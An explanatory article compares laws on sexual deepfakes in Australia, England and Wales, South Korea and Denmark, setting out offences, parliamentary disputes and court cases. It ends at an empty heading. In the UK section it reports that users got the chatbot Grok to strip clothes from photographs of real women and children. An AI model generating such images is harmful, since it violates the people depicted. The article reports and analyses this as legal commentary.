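# Deepfake laws in the UK, South Korea, Australia and Denmark

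## What deepfake laws forbid, and Australia's 2024 offence of sharing

A deepfake is an image, video or recording, made or altered by software, that realistically shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. The word dates from 2017, when a Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted fake sexual videos of celebrities. A sexual deepfake shows a real person naked or in a sexual act, and most deepfakes seem to be of this kind. *Sexually explicit deepfakes and the criminal law in NSW* (Gotsis 2025) cites a 2023 count in which 98% of the 95,820 deepfake videos then online were sexual, and 99% of the people in the sexual ones were women. There is no authoritative source for such figures, and some academics advise caution with them.

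A law can forbid making a deepfake, asking someone else to make it, supplying the tool, sharing the result, or possessing or viewing a copy. Australia's federal law punishes sharing. England and Wales also punish making, and South Korea punishes possession and viewing as well. Denmark has proposed a civil right against realistic imitations of anyone's face or voice, whether or not they are sexual.

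Under criminal law, the state prosecutes and a court can send the offender to prison. Under civil law, the injured person or a regulator brings the case, and the usual result is a payment or an order to take something down. A consent-based criminal offence depends on the depicted person's lack of consent, whatever the offender's motive. A motive requirement means the prosecution must also prove a purpose, such as causing distress or distributing the deepfake, so an offender who meant it as a joke may escape conviction. Sexual images of children fall under separate, older laws.

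The comparison uses one hypothetical case throughout. A uses an app to make a nude image of a colleague, B. A sends it privately to C, who opens and saves it and later posts it on a public website. All three are adults, and B did not consent to any of this.

### The gap in the old federal law

Before September 2024, Australia's federal Criminal Code already contained an offence that appeared to cover A and C. It was an aggravated, or more serious, form of the crime of using a carriage service (the Australian legal term for a telephone, internet or similar communications service) to menace, harass or cause offence. It carried a higher maximum penalty and applied when the offender had transmitted "private sexual material". Prosecutors therefore had to prove the menace, harassment or offence first, and then show that the image met the definition of that material.

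The definition was the harder part. It required circumstances in which a reasonable person would expect privacy, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Introduction* (2024), the opening chapter of a Senate committee's report on the reform. The report's second chapter, *Key Issues*, includes an example from the federal prosecution service in which someone puts a victim's face onto a publicly available pornographic video. The face is the only part of the victim in the video, and nobody can expect privacy for a face. The old offence would probably have applied if the offender had started from a nude photograph taken in secret. It therefore worked best when the fake contained a real private image of the victim, and A, whose app needs only an ordinary photograph of B with clothes on, might well have escaped it.

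State laws filled some of the gap. Codea's *The Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Act 2024* describes many state offences of distributing intimate images as broad enough to cover synthetic ones, though largely untested. Attorney-General Mark Dreyfus introduced a federal bill on 5 June 2024. Parliament passed it on 21 August, as Dreyfus announced in *New criminal laws to combat sexually explicit deepfakes* (2024), and it took effect on 3 September.

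### Section 474.17A, element by element

Australia's *Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Act 2024* replaced the old offence with a free-standing one. The prosecution no longer has to prove menace or harassment. The Act also removed the phrase "private sexual material".

The first element is that the accused used a carriage service to transmit material depicting another person. "Transmit" includes making available, publishing, distributing, advertising and promoting, so it covers private messages as well as public posts. Once the prosecution has proved that conduct, the Code presumes that the accused used a carriage service to do it. Showing someone a picture in person on a phone is not transmission, so the offence does not cover it.

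The other person must be, or appear to be, at least 18. The material must depict, or appear to depict, that person in a sexual pose or sexual activity, or show their sexual organs or anal region or, if the person is female, her breasts.

The offence does not depend on motive, but the accused must either know that the person does not consent to the transmission or be reckless about it. Recklessness ordinarily means knowing of a substantial risk, here that the person does not consent, and unjustifiably taking it. The Act extends it to include "not giving any thought to whether or not the person is consenting", so someone who forwards an image without ever considering whether the person in it consents can be guilty.

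A separate subsection covers deepfakes by making it irrelevant whether the material is unaltered or was created or altered using technology. The word "realistic" appears only in an explanatory note, which mentions images, video and audio that give "a realistic but false depiction of the person". Professor Jonathan Clough told the committee that the offence itself should make the point clearer, while the Australian Federal Police preferred wording that new technology would not overtake. It is hard to predict how a court would treat an obviously unreal drawing of B.

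The offence has four exceptions. Three cover law enforcement, court proceedings, and genuine medical or scientific purposes. The fourth applies if a reasonable person would consider the transmission acceptable, given factors such as its content and circumstances, the vulnerability of the person shown, the effect on their privacy, and their relationship to the sender. An accused who relies on an exception must point to some evidence for it, and the prosecution must then prove that the exception does not apply. The maximum penalty is six years in prison.

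### The seven-year offences

Section 474.17AA adds two aggravated offences, each with a maximum of seven years. Both require the prosecution to prove the basic offence first.

One aggravated offence applies to an offender who was "responsible for the creation or alteration of the material". The Attorney-General's Department justified the extra year by arguing that making and sending a deepfake is worse than passing along someone else's. If a jury doubts that the accused made the image, it can still convict them of the six-year offence. The Act also covers images made before 3 September 2024 if someone transmits them after that date.

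The other applies to an offender against whom courts have already made three or more civil penalty orders under the Online Safety Act 2021, for posting or threatening to post intimate images or for ignoring certain removal notices. It may rarely be used. Julie Inman Grant, the federal eSafety Commissioner, told the committee that to her knowledge nobody had offended more than three times, and her office settles most cases informally. Support services for victims wanted the threshold lowered to one order. The department replied that it had kept the number from the old law and that three orders show a pattern. The committee sympathised with the critics and recommended a review after two years, a period that ended in September 2026. The government accepted the recommendation.

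### Why making an image is left to the states

A person who makes a sexual deepfake but doesn't share it commits no federal crime. Many witnesses thought this was the bill's main fault. The Australian Human Rights Commission wanted an offence that covered images made solely for personal use. Professor Clare McGlynn and Rüya Tuna Toparlak compared making a sexual deepfake to voyeurism, which legal systems punish even when the victim never learns of it and the voyeur never meant to share anything.

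The department's answer relied on the Constitution, which lets the federal parliament legislate only on certain subjects. These include communications services but not crime in general, and the states usually deal with what the department called "pure creation".

That explains why the Act has no blanket offence of making sexual deepfakes, but not really why it has no making offence at all. Two witnesses, Michael Bradley and Vinny Vijay, argued that generating an image with AI requires a carriage service anyway, so federal power would cover it. This seems right for a website that generates images on its own servers, but less obviously right for software running offline. Existing law offers a better argument. As Gotsis sets out, it is already a federal crime to produce child abuse material for use through a carriage service, and Parliament could presumably have written the same offence for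 sexual deepfakes of adults, covering people who make them to send to others. Clough suggested two other routes, an offence of accessing such material online and the external affairs power, which could rest on Australia's treaty obligations. These were opinions given at a hearing, and a court might reject some of them, but they suggest that Parliament could have criminalised at least some making of sexual deepfakes.

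The committee recommended that the states and the federal government develop matching offences for creating deepfakes. The government accepted this in the Attorney-General's Department's *Government Response to Senate Standing Committee on Legal and Constitutional Affairs*, but it promised only to keep working with the states and gave no draft or deadline.

At least three states now punish making:

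- Victoria legislated in 2022. Its offence covers producing an intimate image without consent and contrary to community standards, and "produce" includes generating the image digitally. The maximum is three years.
- In New South Wales the older offence punished a person who "records" an intimate image, and Gotsis doubted that generating one counted as recording. The state amended the law in 2025. "Produce" now includes digital generation, according to Mondaq's *The Offence of Producing or Distributing Deepfake Porn Without Consent in NSW*, and the NSW Department of Communities and Justice adds that threatening to make such material is a crime too.
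- South Australia's law, as described by Stevens, in *Artificially generated content*, covers creating and distributing humiliating, degrading or invasive deepfakes.

### What the Senate inquiry disputed

Most people who gave evidence supported the bill's purpose, but lawyers criticised it sharply as too broad. The new offence covers real images as well as fake ones, so dropping the expectation of privacy also changed the law for ordinary photographs. The Senate's Scrutiny of Bills Committee, which checks bills for their effect on personal rights, asked whether the offence might now catch non-sexual nudity, what a "sexual pose" was, and whether the government had considered keeping the old offence and adding one for deepfakes alone. The Law Council of Australia, the national body for the legal profession, feared that police and prosecutors would be left to decide whether to prosecute innocuous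 conduct. The department regarded the reasonable-person exception as the safeguard.

But that safeguard applies only if the accused raises it. The Law Council and Clough wanted the offence itself to require the prosecution to prove from the start that the sharing was unacceptable, as it must in Victoria. The department said that the exceptions kept the offence proportionate and in line with community standards. The critics had the stronger argument on this point, because the department's answer explains why the exceptions exist but not why the accused should have to raise them.

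Another difficulty was that the Act does not define consent. Clough also noted that the prosecution apparently has to prove only that the accused knew consent was absent or was reckless about it, not that it was absent. Read literally, this would allow the conviction of someone who gave consent no thought, even if the person depicted had agreed. The department replied that consent has its ordinary meaning of free and voluntary agreement, and that the Law Reform Commission was already examining consent more widely.

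Witnesses also disagreed about punishment. Comparable state offences carry about three years in prison, and the Law Council thought six or seven years too harsh for an offence that requires only recklessness. The Human Rights Commission and the committee both found the penalties appropriate. The Law Council also wanted the chief federal prosecutor's consent to be required before a child under 16 could be charged, since criminal responsibility for federal offences begins at ten and pupils had already made deepfakes of school staff. The Act does not include this requirement, although senior prosecutors must approve cases against juveniles.

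The new offence does not cover threats to share an image, because it applies only once someone transmits the image. The eSafety Commissioner told the inquiry that sexual extortion was the form of image-based abuse people reported to her office most often. The older crime of menacing or harassing may still cover a threat sent by phone or email, but it does not cover one made face to face.

### The first sentence, and the Rotondo case

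William Yeates, a law student from Adelaide, was the first person prosecuted under the Act. He took photographs from a teenager's social media account, turned them into sexual images and videos, added offensive captions and posted them on X and another site. He was 18 when he committed the offences, which ran from October 2024 to February 2025, according to Mamamia's *'I was not yours to expose.'* (2026). He faced 20 federal charges, and prosecutors withdrew some of them after he pleaded guilty, Arise News reported in *First Prosecution Of its Kind As Teen Faces Charges*.

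On 27 October 2026 Judge Anne Barnett sentenced him to two years and three months, fully suspended on condition of a three-year good behaviour bond. The Queenslander's *‘Degrading’: deepfake porn offender spared time in jail* (2026) gives her reasons. She called the offending particularly serious because the material could reach a very large audience and stay online indefinitely, and noted that the victim had first seen her school graduation photo on a pornographic website. She weighed this against his youth, guilty plea, remorse, mental health diagnoses and clean record.

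She also found "no malicious motive", according to IBTimes UK's *Australian Man Who Made Deepfake Porn of Teenage Girl Avoids Jail* (2026); Yeates had irrationally come to believe that he and the victim were in a relationship. If prosecutors had needed to prove an intention to cause distress, that finding could have defeated their case, but under a consent-based offence it could affect only the sentence. Because Yeates pleaded guilty, the case did not test the wording that the lawyers had disputed.

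The best-known Australian deepfake case was a civil one. In 2023 the eSafety Commissioner sued Anthony Rotondo under the Online Safety Act, in her first such case over deepfakes. Rotondo had posted sexual deepfakes of prominent Australian women on a website that has since closed. In September 2025 the Federal Court ordered him to pay A$343,500, according to the eSafety Commissioner's *Court orders $343,500 penalty for posting deepfakes of Australian women*. The maximum penalty for an individual who posts one intimate image without consent is 500 penalty units, or A$165,000 at the 2025 rate, so the total must cover several breaches.

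The civil scheme helps victims because the regulator brings the case and can order websites to remove the image. In 2023–24 the regulator received 7,270 reports of intimate images, real and fake, shared without consent, and by its own count got 98% of the reported material removed. The scheme is less dependable as punishment. The Australian Federal Police Association told the Senate inquiry that an offender with little income and few assets is effectively immune to a civil penalty.

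A criminal court also found Rotondo guilty of 17 offences, including distributing intimate images, distributing child exploitation material and stalking, and sentenced him to two years, which he had already served while awaiting the outcome, according to Information Age's *Deepfake creator jailed over sexualised images*. Police had arrested him in October 2023, almost a year before the new federal offence existed.

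### Proposals on tools and on likeness

None of these cases involved the companies behind the software. A nudification tool turns a picture of a clothed person into a fake nude, and the Act contains no offence of supplying one. In September 2025 the eSafety Commissioner used an industry standard on child sexual exploitation material to formally warn a British company whose two nudification websites had about 100,000 Australian visitors a month. A 2025 bill from the independent MP Kate Chaney, explained in *Criminal Code Amendment (Using Technology to Generate Child Abuse Material) Bill 2025* (Chaney, 2025), also concerned tools for making child abuse material. That September the government announced a broader plan to restrict access to nudification tools and make technology companies responsible for blocking them.

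In November 2025, independent senator David Pocock proposed the My Face, My Rights bill, which would let people sue over deepfakes of themselves and give the eSafety Commissioner power to have the deepfakes removed. It is the closest Australian counterpart to the Danish proposal because it covers non-sexual deepfakes as well as sexual ones.

### The Act applied to A, B and C

Making a deepfake nude image of someone is not a federal crime in Australia. It is probably a state crime in Victoria and New South Wales, and also in South Australia if the image counts as humiliating, degrading or invasive.

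In Australia, A commits a federal offence by sending C a deepfake that appears to show B naked over a carriage service, such as the internet, if A knows that B has not agreed or never thinks about whether B has. If A also made the image, the maximum sentence is seven years. Saying that the message was private, or a joke between friends, would not help A unless a court thought a reasonable person would find sending the image acceptable.

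C does not break the Act by opening and saving the image, but faces up to six years in prison for posting it. "I assumed B was fine with it" is a weak defence if C never thought about B's consent. The eSafety Commissioner could also order the website to remove the image and seek a civil penalty against C. If C had edited the image before posting it, a prosecutor could argue that C was responsible for its "alteration", and C's maximum sentence would then rise to seven years as well.

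## The United Kingdom: from sharing to making sexual deepfakes

England and Wales made it a crime to share sexual deepfakes in January 2024 and to make them in February 2026. The sharing offences came from the Online Safety Act 2023, which mostly covers what internet companies must do about illegal content. The making offence came from the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Both Acts added sections to an older law on sexual crime, and neither set of offences extends to Scotland or Northern Ireland.

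### Four ways to commit the sharing offence

Under section 66B of the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*, a person commits an offence by intentionally sharing a photograph or film that "shows, or appears to show" someone else in an intimate state, if that other person does not consent and the sharer does not reasonably believe that they do. The section also creates three more serious offences, each with its own mental element.

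| Offence | Purpose or state of mind the prosecution must also prove | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing (the base offence) | None | 6 months |
| Sharing to cause distress | Intention to cause the person alarm, distress or humiliation | 2 years |
| Sharing for sexual gratification | Purpose of gratifying the sharer or someone else | 2 years |
| Threatening to share | Intention that the victim, or someone who knows them, will fear the threat, or recklessness about it | 2 years |

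A court that doubts the motive can still convict the accused of the base offence.

The words "appears to show" and the definition of a photograph both extend the law to deepfakes. *The Law and Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Images (‘Deepfakes’)*, a guide from the British online safety charity SWGfL, quotes the definition, which includes an image "made or altered by computer graphics" that looks like a photograph. The law therefore treats fake and real nudes alike.

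The *Sexual Offences Act 2003* defines sharing something as giving it, showing it or making it available to another person by any means. Showing someone the image on a phone is enough, which it would not be under the Australian Act. An internet service that only carries the image does not share it. The threat offence also fills a gap that Australia left. It applies even if the image does not exist, so a blackmailer who only pretends to have made a deepfake can be guilty.

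Scottish law on sharing also covers altered images, but the prosecution must prove that the offender intended to cause fear, alarm or distress, or was reckless about causing it. Northern Ireland's sharing offence covers only real images, so sending someone a sexual deepfake is not in itself an intimate image offence there. Neither country has an offence of making sexual deepfakes. In August, Bailie told members of the Northern Ireland Assembly that the Scottish government had recently consulted on a consent-based offence (*Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, 2026). Northern Ireland's Department of Justice has consulted on criminalising both making and sharing them.

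### How the making offence came about

The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended much of this scheme of sharing offences in 2022 but advised against making it an offence to create a sexual image of someone without their consent. It accepted that doing so violates the person, but thought the harm was less serious if nobody shared the image. It also worried that the offence would be hard to enforce and would criminalise too many people.

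The Conservative government took a different view in April 2024 and proposed an offence of creating sexual deepfakes of adults, punishable by an unlimited fine. The offence would have required a motive, such as an intention to alarm, distress or humiliate the victim. The proposal was part of a criminal justice bill that lapsed when the prime minister called a general election for July.

That September Baroness Owen, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, introduced her own bill, under which lack of consent was enough. It also covered asking someone else to make the image. Private members' bills rarely become law without government support, and Owen pursued the same aims by amending a government data bill. The Lords agreed to an amendment on 5 February 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Provisions regarding intimate image-related offences in Data (Use and Access) Act*, and the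 bill received royal assent on 19 June.

The resulting section 138 was a compromise. Owen got the consent test and the offence of requesting. Ministers kept a "reasonable excuse" defence, which she had opposed, but the Act requires them to review it and report to Parliament by early February 2028, within two years of commencement.

### Should prosecutors have to prove a motive?

Supporters of a motive requirement mostly fear that the law would otherwise reach too far. A fake that nobody else sees is closer to a private fantasy than a posted image is, and a conviction under a sexual offences statute is a heavy consequence for an 18-year-old who did something stupid with an app. Requiring a bad purpose is one way to keep such people out of court.

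However, a making offence that required an intention to distress the victim would miss many of the people whom the sharing offences already miss. Someone who makes a sexual deepfake and hides it usually intends that the victim will never find out, and so does not intend to distress them. Adding sexual gratification as an alternative purpose helps, but it still leaves out someone who makes the image for money or to impress friends, and prosecutors would have to prove the maker's purpose.

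In England, a 2015 offence covered disclosing private sexual images only if the offender intended to cause distress. 5KBW, a set of barristers' chambers, notes that lawyers considered this requirement an important reason for the low number of prosecutions, and the 2023 Act removed it from the base offence. The Australian judge's finding that William Yeates had no malicious motive also suggests that such a requirement can make prosecution harder.

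The arguments against making motive a condition of guilt seem stronger. Motive can still affect how serious the crime is, as it does in section 66B. Oddly, Parliament did not do the same for the offence of making deepfakes. Someone who makes a deepfake to humiliate a colleague faces the same six-month maximum as someone who makes one out of curiosity, unless they go on to share it or threaten to.

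### Sections 66E and 66F, element by element

Section 138 added two offences to the Sexual Offences Act, one for creating a purported intimate image of an adult and one for requesting its creation. Under section 66E, it is a crime to intentionally create such an image without the person's consent, unless the creator reasonably believes that the person consents.

A purported intimate image must meet three conditions:

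- It looks like a photograph or film of the person, or contains something that does, but at least part of it is not genuine.
- It appears to be of an adult. The overall impression decides this, even if some features look younger.
- It appears to show the person in an intimate state, which has the same meaning as in the sharing offences. That covers sexual acts, using the toilet, and exposed genitals, buttocks or breasts, including when only underwear or see-through clothing covers them.

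Whether a belief in consent is reasonable depends on all the circumstances, including any steps the accused took to find out. This test is stricter than recklessness in one respect, because someone who sincerely but unreasonably believes that the other person consents is guilty.

Section 66F makes it a crime to ask for such an image without the depicted person's consent to the request, whether or not anyone makes the image and wherever in the world the person asked may be. Accepting an offer to make one counts as asking, and so does a public post addressed to nobody in particular. A person can also commit the offence by asking for a particular detail to be included in the image or left out.

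The Act does not define "creates", which leaves some doubt about how it applies to image generators. The natural reading is that a person who types a prompt and receives a fake nude has created it. It is less clear whether a person commits an offence if the software refuses, because section 66F refers to requests to a "person or persons", and English law does not generally punish attempts at crimes that only magistrates can try. A public post asking a chatbot for the image probably still counts as a request under section 66F, because other people can read it, but a private prompt that fails may not.

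An accused person can avoid conviction by proving a "reasonable excuse", a term the Act does not define. This burden is heavier than the one Australia places on an accused who relies on an exception.

Only magistrates' courts can try the two offences, so there is no jury. The maximum sentence is six months in prison, a fine, or both. Courts can also confiscate the image and anything containing it, such as a phone or laptop. Prosecutors normally have six months from the crime to start a case of this kind, but for making and requesting they have up to three years, if they act within six months of having enough evidence. The longer limit matters because victims may not learn for a long time that a fake exists.

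### What the offences leave out

A deepfake of a politician taking a bribe is not a purported intimate image. A cloned voice is not one either, even if the words are sexual, because the offence covers only images. An obvious cartoon is also excluded because it does not appear to be a photograph. Cropping or brightening a real nude photograph does not count as "creating" unless the change adds a person or reveals something intimate that the original did not show.

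Swimwear is a harder case. The definition of an intimate state includes a body covered only by underwear, but it excludes anything "of a kind ordinarily seen in public", apart from breastfeeding. A fake of B in a bikini might therefore be lawful to make, even though a fake of B in underwear is not. A court could still decide from the pose or setting that the bikini image was sexual.

### Seven months of delay, and Grok

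After royal assent, the government still had to set a date for the making offence to come into force. It did not do so for months, although it brought other parts of the same Act into force in August, September, November and December 2025. Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images*, a law firm's note on the offence, records complaints that ministers were stalling.

In late 2025, reports emerged that users were getting Grok, the AI chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X, to remove the clothes from photographs of real women and children, and that the images were spreading across the network (Simmons & Simmons, *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*). Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, told the House of Commons that the government would now bring the offence into force. A justice minister signed *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*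 on 15 January, and the offence took effect on 6 February.

The making offence does not apply to anything done before that date, so prosecutors cannot use it against the people who made the images that caused the scandal. They could charge those who shared the images, but the base sharing offence still has the ordinary six-month time limit. For an image posted in early January 2026, that limit expired in July. Since then, prosecutors have only been able to charge the versions of the sharing offence that require a motive, or a different crime.

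### Ofcom's investigation of X

Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act against companies. On 12 January 2026 Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation into whether X had met its duties to protect people in the UK from illegal content. Three days later X said that it had introduced measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Ofcom welcomed this and carried on. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, began an investigation too, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*

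The procedure is deliberately slow. If Ofcom thinks a company has broken the law, it must issue a provisional decision and let the company respond before making a final one. It can then fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Early in the investigation, Ofcom's reply to a freedom of information request, *Enforcement action against X (Twitter) under the Online Safety Act*, confirmed that it had issued no contravention notice to X or to xAI, which developed Grok. On 14 October 2026, nine months after the investigation opened, Ofcom was still publishing updates on it, alongside its review of how X handles reports of hate and terror content.

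The case also exposed a gap in the Online Safety Act. The Act covers Grok's images on X because X users can see each other's posts. It does not cover a chatbot that interacts only with its own user, does not search multiple websites or databases and does not generate pornography, as Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) explains. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers bring such services under the Online Safety Act, but this power does not itself impose any duties on the services.

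### The Crime and Policing Act 2026

The same Act, which received royal assent on 29 April 2026, also targets the tools and the websites. Only some of it came into force on 29 June 2026, although Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) gives that date for the whole Act.

Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a nudification tool, which the Act calls a "generator of purported intimate images". The tool can be a program or an online service. The test is whether a reasonable person would consider that the accused made or supplied it to generate such images. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, compared with six months for using the tool. If a company commits the offence, directors and managers who consented to it or connived at it are also guilty.

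The offence clearly covers an app sold for undressing people. A general image generator that users can prompt to do the same is a less clear case, and its maker would have a defence if it could prove that it took all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual use. Many such apps come from abroad, and the Act extends the offence to conduct overseas only for certain defendants, such as UK nationals and companies formed in the UK. Whether a foreign company commits the offence by serving English customers may depend on where a court thinks the supply takes place. The Home Office published its police guidance on the offence, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators*, only in October 2026.

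The 48-hour rule is also in force. Social networks and search engines must run systems designed to remove an intimate image, or drop it from search results, within 48 hours of a report from the person shown or someone acting for them. The systems must also cover copies that the company identifies. Because the duty is to have proportionate systems, one late removal does not automatically put a company in breach. A company may also leave an image up if it considers that the image is not an unlawfully shared intimate image. A company commits a crime if Ofcom formally orders it to comply and it fails to do so without a reasonable excuse. In September Ofcom warned technology firms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of intimate images and deepfakes.

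Other measures have no start date yet. Section 102 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* will let a court order an offender to delete an image or take it off a website. Disobeying a deletion order will carry up to five years in prison. These orders fill a gap, because seizing a laptop does not remove a copy stored online. Schedule 13 of the Act, also not yet in force, will give the base sharing offence the same three-year limit as the making offence.

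### Enforcement so far

It is too early to judge how well the offence of making sexual deepfakes works, and the obstacles are as much practical as legal. IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026) reported in October that anonymity, access to platforms' data and international borders can hinder prosecutions over images made with Grok. Investigators may have only a username, and a company in another country may hold the records that would identify the offender.

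One recent conviction shows how much can depend on other evidence. Jakob Ward stalked a childhood friend, Paris Shears, using fake accounts, AI-generated intimate images and threatening packages, according to Tech Times UK's *Woman Thought Abusive Ex Was Behind AI Deepfakes* (2026). Shears suspected a former partner and confided in Ward about the harassment, but DNA evidence identified Ward as the stalker. Without the packages, the police might have had only the accounts and the images. The case also suggests that convictions under the new sections will undercount deepfake abuse, since prosecutors may prefer a charge such as stalking that covers all of the conduct.

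### English law applied to A, B and C

A commits an offence as soon as the app produces the nude image of B, even if A never shows it to anyone. A's reasons do not matter, and believing that B would have found it funny is no defence unless A had reasonable grounds to believe that B consented. The maximum sentence for creating the image is six months in prison. The app's supplier may be guilty of the more serious offence under section 99.

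Sending the image to C, even in a private message, is a second offence. It carries another six months, or up to two years if A meant to humiliate B or sent it for C's sexual gratification.

C probably commits no offence by opening and saving the image, because these sections do not punish viewing or possession. A prosecutor might argue that saving a file "creates" a new image, since English courts have held that downloading an indecent photograph of a child counts as "making" one. But the 2026 Act contains a separate offence of copying an intimate image, which suggests that Parliament did not think the existing law covered copying. That offence is not yet in force, and it would not apply to C because it covers only images sent by the person shown in them. If C asked A for the picture, however, that request is an offence under section 66F.

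If C posts the image on a public website, C is guilty of sharing it and faces the same maximum penalties as A. B can report the post, and if the Online Safety Act regulates the site, the site's systems should take the image down within 48 hours. If B finds the post only after seven months, prosecutors can still charge A with making the image, but they can no longer charge C with the base sharing offence. To convict C of sharing, they would have to prove one of the two motives.

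## South Korea: punishing possession and viewing

South Korea has punished sexual deepfakes since 2020, when it added Article 14-2 to its Act on Special Cases Concerning the Punishment of Sexual Crimes. The original penalties were up to five years in prison or a fine of up to 50 million won (about US$38,000), and up to seven years in prison if the offender acted for profit, according to Cho's *Maximum 7 Years Imprisonment for Commercial Deepfake Pornographic Composites*.

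The article had two large gaps. Making a sexual deepfake was a crime only if the maker intended to distribute it, so someone with fakes of colleagues on their phone could say they were for private use. The article also did not cover people who viewed deepfakes. *Ex-Girlfriend and Unspecified Women's Sexual Exploitation 'Deepfake' Viewers Cannot Be Punished* (Jo and Jang, 2022) describes a man who put his former girlfriend's face on another person's body and spread the videos on Instagram. Police sent him to prosecutors, but the viewers had committed no crime, because viewing was illegal only when the victim was a child.

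### The Telegram chat rooms

In August 2024 the journalist Ko Narin reported in the newspaper *Hankyoreh* that men had made and shared sexual deepfakes of women they had studied with at Seoul National University. Ko also found a group of more than 2,000 members for pupils at a single school, according to CBS News' *South Korea set to criminalize possessing or watching sexually explicit deepfake videos* (2024). Members of other chat rooms on the messaging app Telegram traded fakes of classmates, colleagues and relatives, some made from the victims' own social media photos.

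Schools had reported 617 victims that year by 6 September, including 588 students and 27 teachers. *경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제* (백 and 박, 2025), a report for a public research foundation near Seoul, gives this count from the education ministry. Protesters in Seoul on 30 August carried posters calling the state an accomplice.

The National Assembly acted within weeks. Its judiciary committee approved a bill on 25 September 2024, and the full Assembly passed it the next day by 241 votes to 0, with 8 abstentions. The law took effect on 16 October.

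### The amended article

Article 14-2 covers material made by editing, combining or processing photographs, video or audio of a person's face, body or voice, against that person's will, into a form that could arouse sexual desire or shame. The Supreme Court of Korea (2026) restated this wording in an April judgment. The offence is consent-based and includes faked sexual audio, which the English offence of making deepfakes leaves out. The wording does not require the result to look real.

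The main changes, as described in The Asia Business Daily's *Government Strengthens Sentences for Deepfake Sexual Exploitation Materials*, were these:

| Conduct | Before 16 October 2024 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Making | Up to 5 years or 50 million won, if the maker intended to distribute | Up to 7 years or 50 million won, whatever the maker intended |
| Distributing | Up to 5 years or 50 million won | Up to 7 years or 50 million won |
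| Distributing for profit | Up to 7 years | At least 3 years |
| Possessing, buying, storing or viewing | No offence if the person shown was an adult | Up to 3 years or 30 million won |

Distribution includes giving a copy to one person as well as publishing it. Article 14-3 now sets a minimum of one year in prison for blackmailing someone with a sexual deepfake, and three years for using the threat to force the victim to do something. If the victim is a child, a separate amendment raises these minimums to three and five years, according to LatestLY (2024).

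백 and 박 point out that the article applies only when someone has altered existing material, so it may not cover an image of a recognisable person that an AI model generates without an original. It also doesn't cover a post that puts a victim's ordinary photograph beside a sex video of somebody else and lets viewers assume they are the same person.

### The dispute over "knowingly"

Some members of the judiciary committee worried that police might investigate people who had saved or opened a file without realising what it was. The committee therefore added "knowingly" to the paragraph on possession and viewing (The Asia Business Daily, *Possession and Viewing of Deepfake Sexual Crime Material Punished*, 2024).

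The word "knowingly" stayed in the bill for a day. Opposition members proposed an amendment deleting it, and the Assembly adopted the amendment before the final vote, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Possession or Viewing of Deepfake Sexual Exploitation Material Punishable by Imprisonment*. The enacted paragraph, as the Supreme Court restates it, does not contain the word. Daum News' *Assembly passes bills to toughen punishment for deepfake sex crimes* (2024) still described the new law as one against people who knowingly possess and view the material.

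It seems that courts cannot punish people who had no idea they were watching a deepfake, although The Asia Business Daily concluded that they now could. Korean criminal law generally requires offenders to be aware of the facts that make their conduct a crime, even if the offence does not mention knowledge. The Supreme Court took the same approach to the new article, holding that the possession offence begins when someone starts to hold the material knowing what it is. The ruling did not concern viewing, but the same rule should apply because viewing is in the same paragraph of the article.

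The prosecution would therefore have had to prove knowledge with or without the word "knowingly". Deleting it may still have made a small difference. Korean courts usually find intent if a person realises that something may be true and accepts the risk. If "knowingly" had stayed in the law, defendants might have been able to argue that a strong suspicion was not enough.

The Supreme Court also ruled in this case that people can be guilty of possessing deepfakes they saved before the law changed on 16 October 2024, if they kept them afterwards. The defendant had saved 195 sexual deepfakes in 2019 and 2020, including one he had made from a fellow student's photograph, and still had them when investigators seized them in December 2024. The Gwangju High Court acquitted him of possessing them because prosecutors had not proved that he took any new step to keep control of the files after the change.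 The Supreme Court overturned that decision and sent the case back. It held that possession continues for as long as a person controls a file, so he could be guilty for the two months after the change, though not for the years before.

### Undercover police and state deletion

A ban on possession and viewing achieves little if the police cannot get into closed chat rooms. Until late 2024 they could investigate digital sex crimes undercover only if the victims were children. On 14 November the Assembly extended this power to cases where the victims are adults, and 272 of the 273 members present voted in favour, according to Daum News' *Undercover probes of digital sex crimes permitted* (2024). The Star's *When adults too need protection* (2024) adds that a prosecutor must request each operation and a court must approve it.

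An undercover investigation on Telegram seems to have led to the arrest of a Seoul police officer on 16 September 2026. Jung (2026) reports in *Police officer arrested over AI-generated sexual deepfakes* that investigators accuse him of making more than 400 sexual deepfakes of people he knew while serving in the force. They say he possessed about 2,600 deepfakes in all, as well as child abuse material and secretly filmed videos.

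In August 2026 the Assembly also passed an amendment that will let prosecutors ask a court to confiscate the proceeds of digital sex crimes without a conviction if the offender has died, fled abroad or cannot be found or identified, according to the Ministry of Justice's *‘독립몰수제’ 도입 ｢범죄수익은닉규제법｣ 개정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2026).

An amendment to the Sexual Violence Prevention and Victims Protection Act may matter more to victims. It makes the state responsible for deleting illegal sexual material, including deepfakes, and for helping victims recover. Local governments share the duty to delete. The amendment also gives a firm legal basis to the National Center for Digital Sexual Crime Response, which opened in 2018 and offers counselling, legal advice and help with evidence.

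In 2025 the centre got 318,000 images and videos taken down for 10,600 people, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea's women web sleuths fight AI deepfake porn* (2026). That total includes real images as well as deepfakes. Clare McGlynn, who criticised the gap in Australia's law, called the Korean approach an example for the rest of the world. But one victim, a member of the military, said people had shared deepfakes of her on encrypted apps that the centre's specialists could not get into.

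### Cases, suspects and sentences

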